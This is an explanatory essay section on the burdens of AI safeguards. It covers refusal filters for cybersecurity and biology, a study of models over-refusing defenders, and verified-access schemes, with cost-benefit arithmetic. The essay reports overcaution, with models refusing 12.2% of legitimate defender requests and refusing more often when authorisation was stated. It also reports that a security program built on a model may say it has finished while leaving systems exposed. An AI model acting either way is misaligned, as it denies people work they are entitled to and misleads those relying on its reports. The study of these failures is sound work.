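Anthropic intends its Fable 5 filters to allow debugging, log analysis and taking malicious software apart to see how it works. It intends them to block penetration testing and writing exploits, even though it describes such work as "part of the day-to-day work of cybersecurity professionals". A middle category covers lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models could also find. Anthropic expects to allow much of this work, but the safety margin still blocks a large fraction of it.

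In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI models refuse to help cybersecurity defenders. They tested three models on 2,390 prompts from a competition in which American student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3.

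The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They also refused some of the most urgent work, including 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software and 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack.

Explaining that the work was authorised seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or some other sign of permission, and 11.6% of those that didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat such claims as a sign of a jailbreak, because people who write jailbreaks make them too. When the researchers removed the claims from refused prompts and tried again, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, since a model may answer the same prompt on a second attempt after refusing it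 on the first.

The true refusal rates are probably lower than Campbell and colleagues reported, because they detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, this method counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. The models also date from 2024, so the study is better evidence of how refusals go wrong than of how often they happen now.

Wrongly refusing a defender can also hurt people who use the software he was trying to protect. Suppose a filter prevents $900,000 of harm by stopping 90 attackers who would each have done $10,000 of damage, but wrongly refuses 5,000 defenders. If each wrongful refusal leaves flaws open that cost the public more than $180 on average, the filter causes more harm than it prevents. If half the attackers do the same damage with another model, the threshold falls to $90.

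These numbers are invented, and defenders can switch models too, as Õunapuu did when Claude Code stopped his security check. But a company may forbid its staff to send confidential code to an unfamiliar provider, while an attacker has no such rule. Campbell and colleagues also warn that a security program built on a model can't always rephrase a refused request, and may report that it has finished while leaving the system exposed.

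### Who qualifies for verified access

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives verified access for security work, has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and writing exploits. Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews every application for it in collaboration with the US government.

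Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. They need a paid subscription and a government identity document, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, but Red Team decisions were taking longer in late 2026 because of high demand. Either wait is too long for a company that discovers an intruder before it has applied, though it is tolerable for planned work.

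Red Team Access can be harder for small firms to get than for large ones. A testing firm qualifies easily if it holds a recognised accreditation or has recent public credit for finding a flaw. Without either, it must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. A capable tester who works alone may therefore not qualify. The firm must also meet security requirements that include background checks and control over its employees' devices.

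Other lawful users can be denied access because of where they work or whom they serve. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Approved firms need separate permission to use the model on behalf of clients.

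OpenAI began its own cybersecurity scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme, now called Daybreak, has two main levels: Blue, which individuals can apply for, and Red, which is only for organisations. On the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue members face the same safeguards as everyone else, so an independent researcher has to choose between a newer model and a more permissive one.

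Individual members must be adults in a supported region, pay for a subscription, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain why it failed. It also admits that it removed some people's access because of its own technical error and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing OpenAI's identity check and still being rejected, after Anthropic had approved him instantly. This is a single complaint, so it can't show how common such rejections are.

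Even an imperfect verification scheme can greatly reduce the number of lawful users blocked for each offender. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 lawful users whom the filter flagged get verified access, and nine of the 90 offenders it stopped also get in with false documents or borrowed accounts. The filter then blocks 1,000 lawful users and 81 offenders, or about 12 lawful users for each offender instead of 56. The 4,000 still have to spend time applying and give up some privacy.

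Stolen and borrowed identities make approved-user schemes less effective. Security keys make it much harder to break into an approved account, because a thief needs the device as well as the password. Anthropic bans long-lasting API keys in its higher tiers, so a stolen key works for less time. It also limits Red Team Access to 75 approved users per organisation, which prevents a firm from admitting hundreds of outsiders.

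None of this stops an approved person from misusing the access or logging in for a friend. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Neither company seems to have published figures on how many approved accounts criminals have stolen, borrowed or rented, so it is hard to say whether nine offenders out of 90 is too high or too low.

### Lost privacy

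AI restrictions can reduce the privacy of people whom no filter flags. Anthropic keeps records of all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. The records contain honest customers' confidential business, which a hacker or a court order could expose. Anthropic also requires data retention for most members of its verification programme. Some organisations with an exemption can avoid it, and Anthropic is developing a way for eligible organisations to keep the records on systems they control.

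Law-abiding users can also lose access when a provider knows too little about its customers. In June 2026, a government order covered only foreign nationals' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the shutdown locked out everyone, including Americans, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. Identity checks might have kept the models available to many lawful users, but all of them would have had to prove their nationality.

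### Customer checks in banking

For decades, anti-money-laundering rules have required banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, in the hope of keeping criminals from using their profits from crime. Like verified access, these rules burden many honest customers to hinder a few criminals.

Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that authorities worldwide intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, or 0.1% (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud*, 2021). Complying with anti-money-laundering rules costs banks and other businesses more than $300 billion, a hundred times the amount intercepted.

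The comparison has two serious weaknesses. Pol concedes that the data are poorly validated and that the findings can't be definitive. Recovered money is also a poor measure of success, because a criminal who gives up a scheme for fear of the bank's checks leaves nothing to recover. If each dollar of criminal income represents a dollar of harm, preventing about a tenth of that harm would cover the cost of the rules, even if the authorities recovered nothing.

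A 2025 review by Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter found no evidence that anti-money-laundering rules deter money laundering, as Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) reports. One reason is that the United States and other rich countries never put important parts of the system into practice. The failure may therefore be partly one of execution, but rules that are only partly carried out still cost honest customers time and money.

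AI companies have some advantages over banks. They can limit identity checks to customers who want unusual capabilities, while almost everyone needs a bank account. They can also see what a customer is trying to do, whereas a bank may see only an amount and a recipient. Pol complains that the banking system has never had a specific, measurable target for reducing crime, so officials judge it by how much activity it generates. AI companies could easily make the same mistake by counting closed accounts and completed identity checks, which would not show whether their restrictions reduce crime.

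### What compliance costs firms

A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, testing and record-keeping over millions of customers, but a small one can't. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission forecast that meeting the requirements for a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value.

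A firm that had to build a quality-management system from scratch would pay far more, initially €193,000 to €330,000 according to a study for the Commission. That is 19% to 33% of revenue for a firm with €1 million in annual sales, but at most 0.33% for one with €100 million. These figures are forecasts, and the duties on high-risk systems mostly concern safety and fundamental rights, so the figures give only a rough idea of what rules against criminal misuse would cost.

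Rules that apply only to developers of the most advanced models exempt most small developers, but small firms can still face restrictions as customers. For example, a start-up can't yet get verified access for a security tool it wants to sell if the tool lets clients type their own questions to Claude. It has to build the tool on a model with ordinary safeguards, use another company's model, or wait.

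### When rare disasters justify small burdens

Supporters of strict safeguards can acknowledge all these burdens and still argue that preventing a rare catastrophe justifies a small burden on many people. Anthropic makes this argument for Fable 5, which it launched with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic", even though it expected this to frustrate legitimate users.

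The reply is sound if the numbers support it. A restriction passes an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits if

fall in the yearly chance of a disaster × harm the disaster would do > yearly burden

If each life is valued at $10 million, a biological attack that killed 10,000 people would cause a loss of $100 billion. With a billion users, the original filter would wrongly flag five million of them, and at $200 each the burden would be $1 billion a year. To justify that burden, the filter would have to lower the yearly chance of an attack by one percentage point. If the chance was only one in a thousand to begin with, eliminating it would be worth just $100 million a year.

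A cheaper or narrower restriction is much more likely to be worthwhile. If the filter sends people to a slightly weaker model, costing them $5 each instead of $200, the total burden falls to $25 million and the filter has to remove only a quarter of the risk to justify it. If the cost stays at $200 each but the filter examines only specialised questions that one user in a hundred asks, the burden is $10 million and the filter has to remove a tenth of the risk.

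Nobody knows how large the risk is or how much of it a safeguard removes. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, but it treats the model as if it could. Even if the model could, a safeguard on it removes little of the risk when an attacker can get similar help from another model.

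The argument does not support rules against romance scams or other common crimes that do limited harm, because there is no rare disaster to outweigh the burden. Even in biology, a safeguard may block rare but very large benefits. In an Anthropic exercise, small teams of biologists spent 16 hours designing a defence against an engineered crop disease, working with AI specialists and a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. If such a disease spread, a rule that kept scientists like them from using the model could also lead to deaths.
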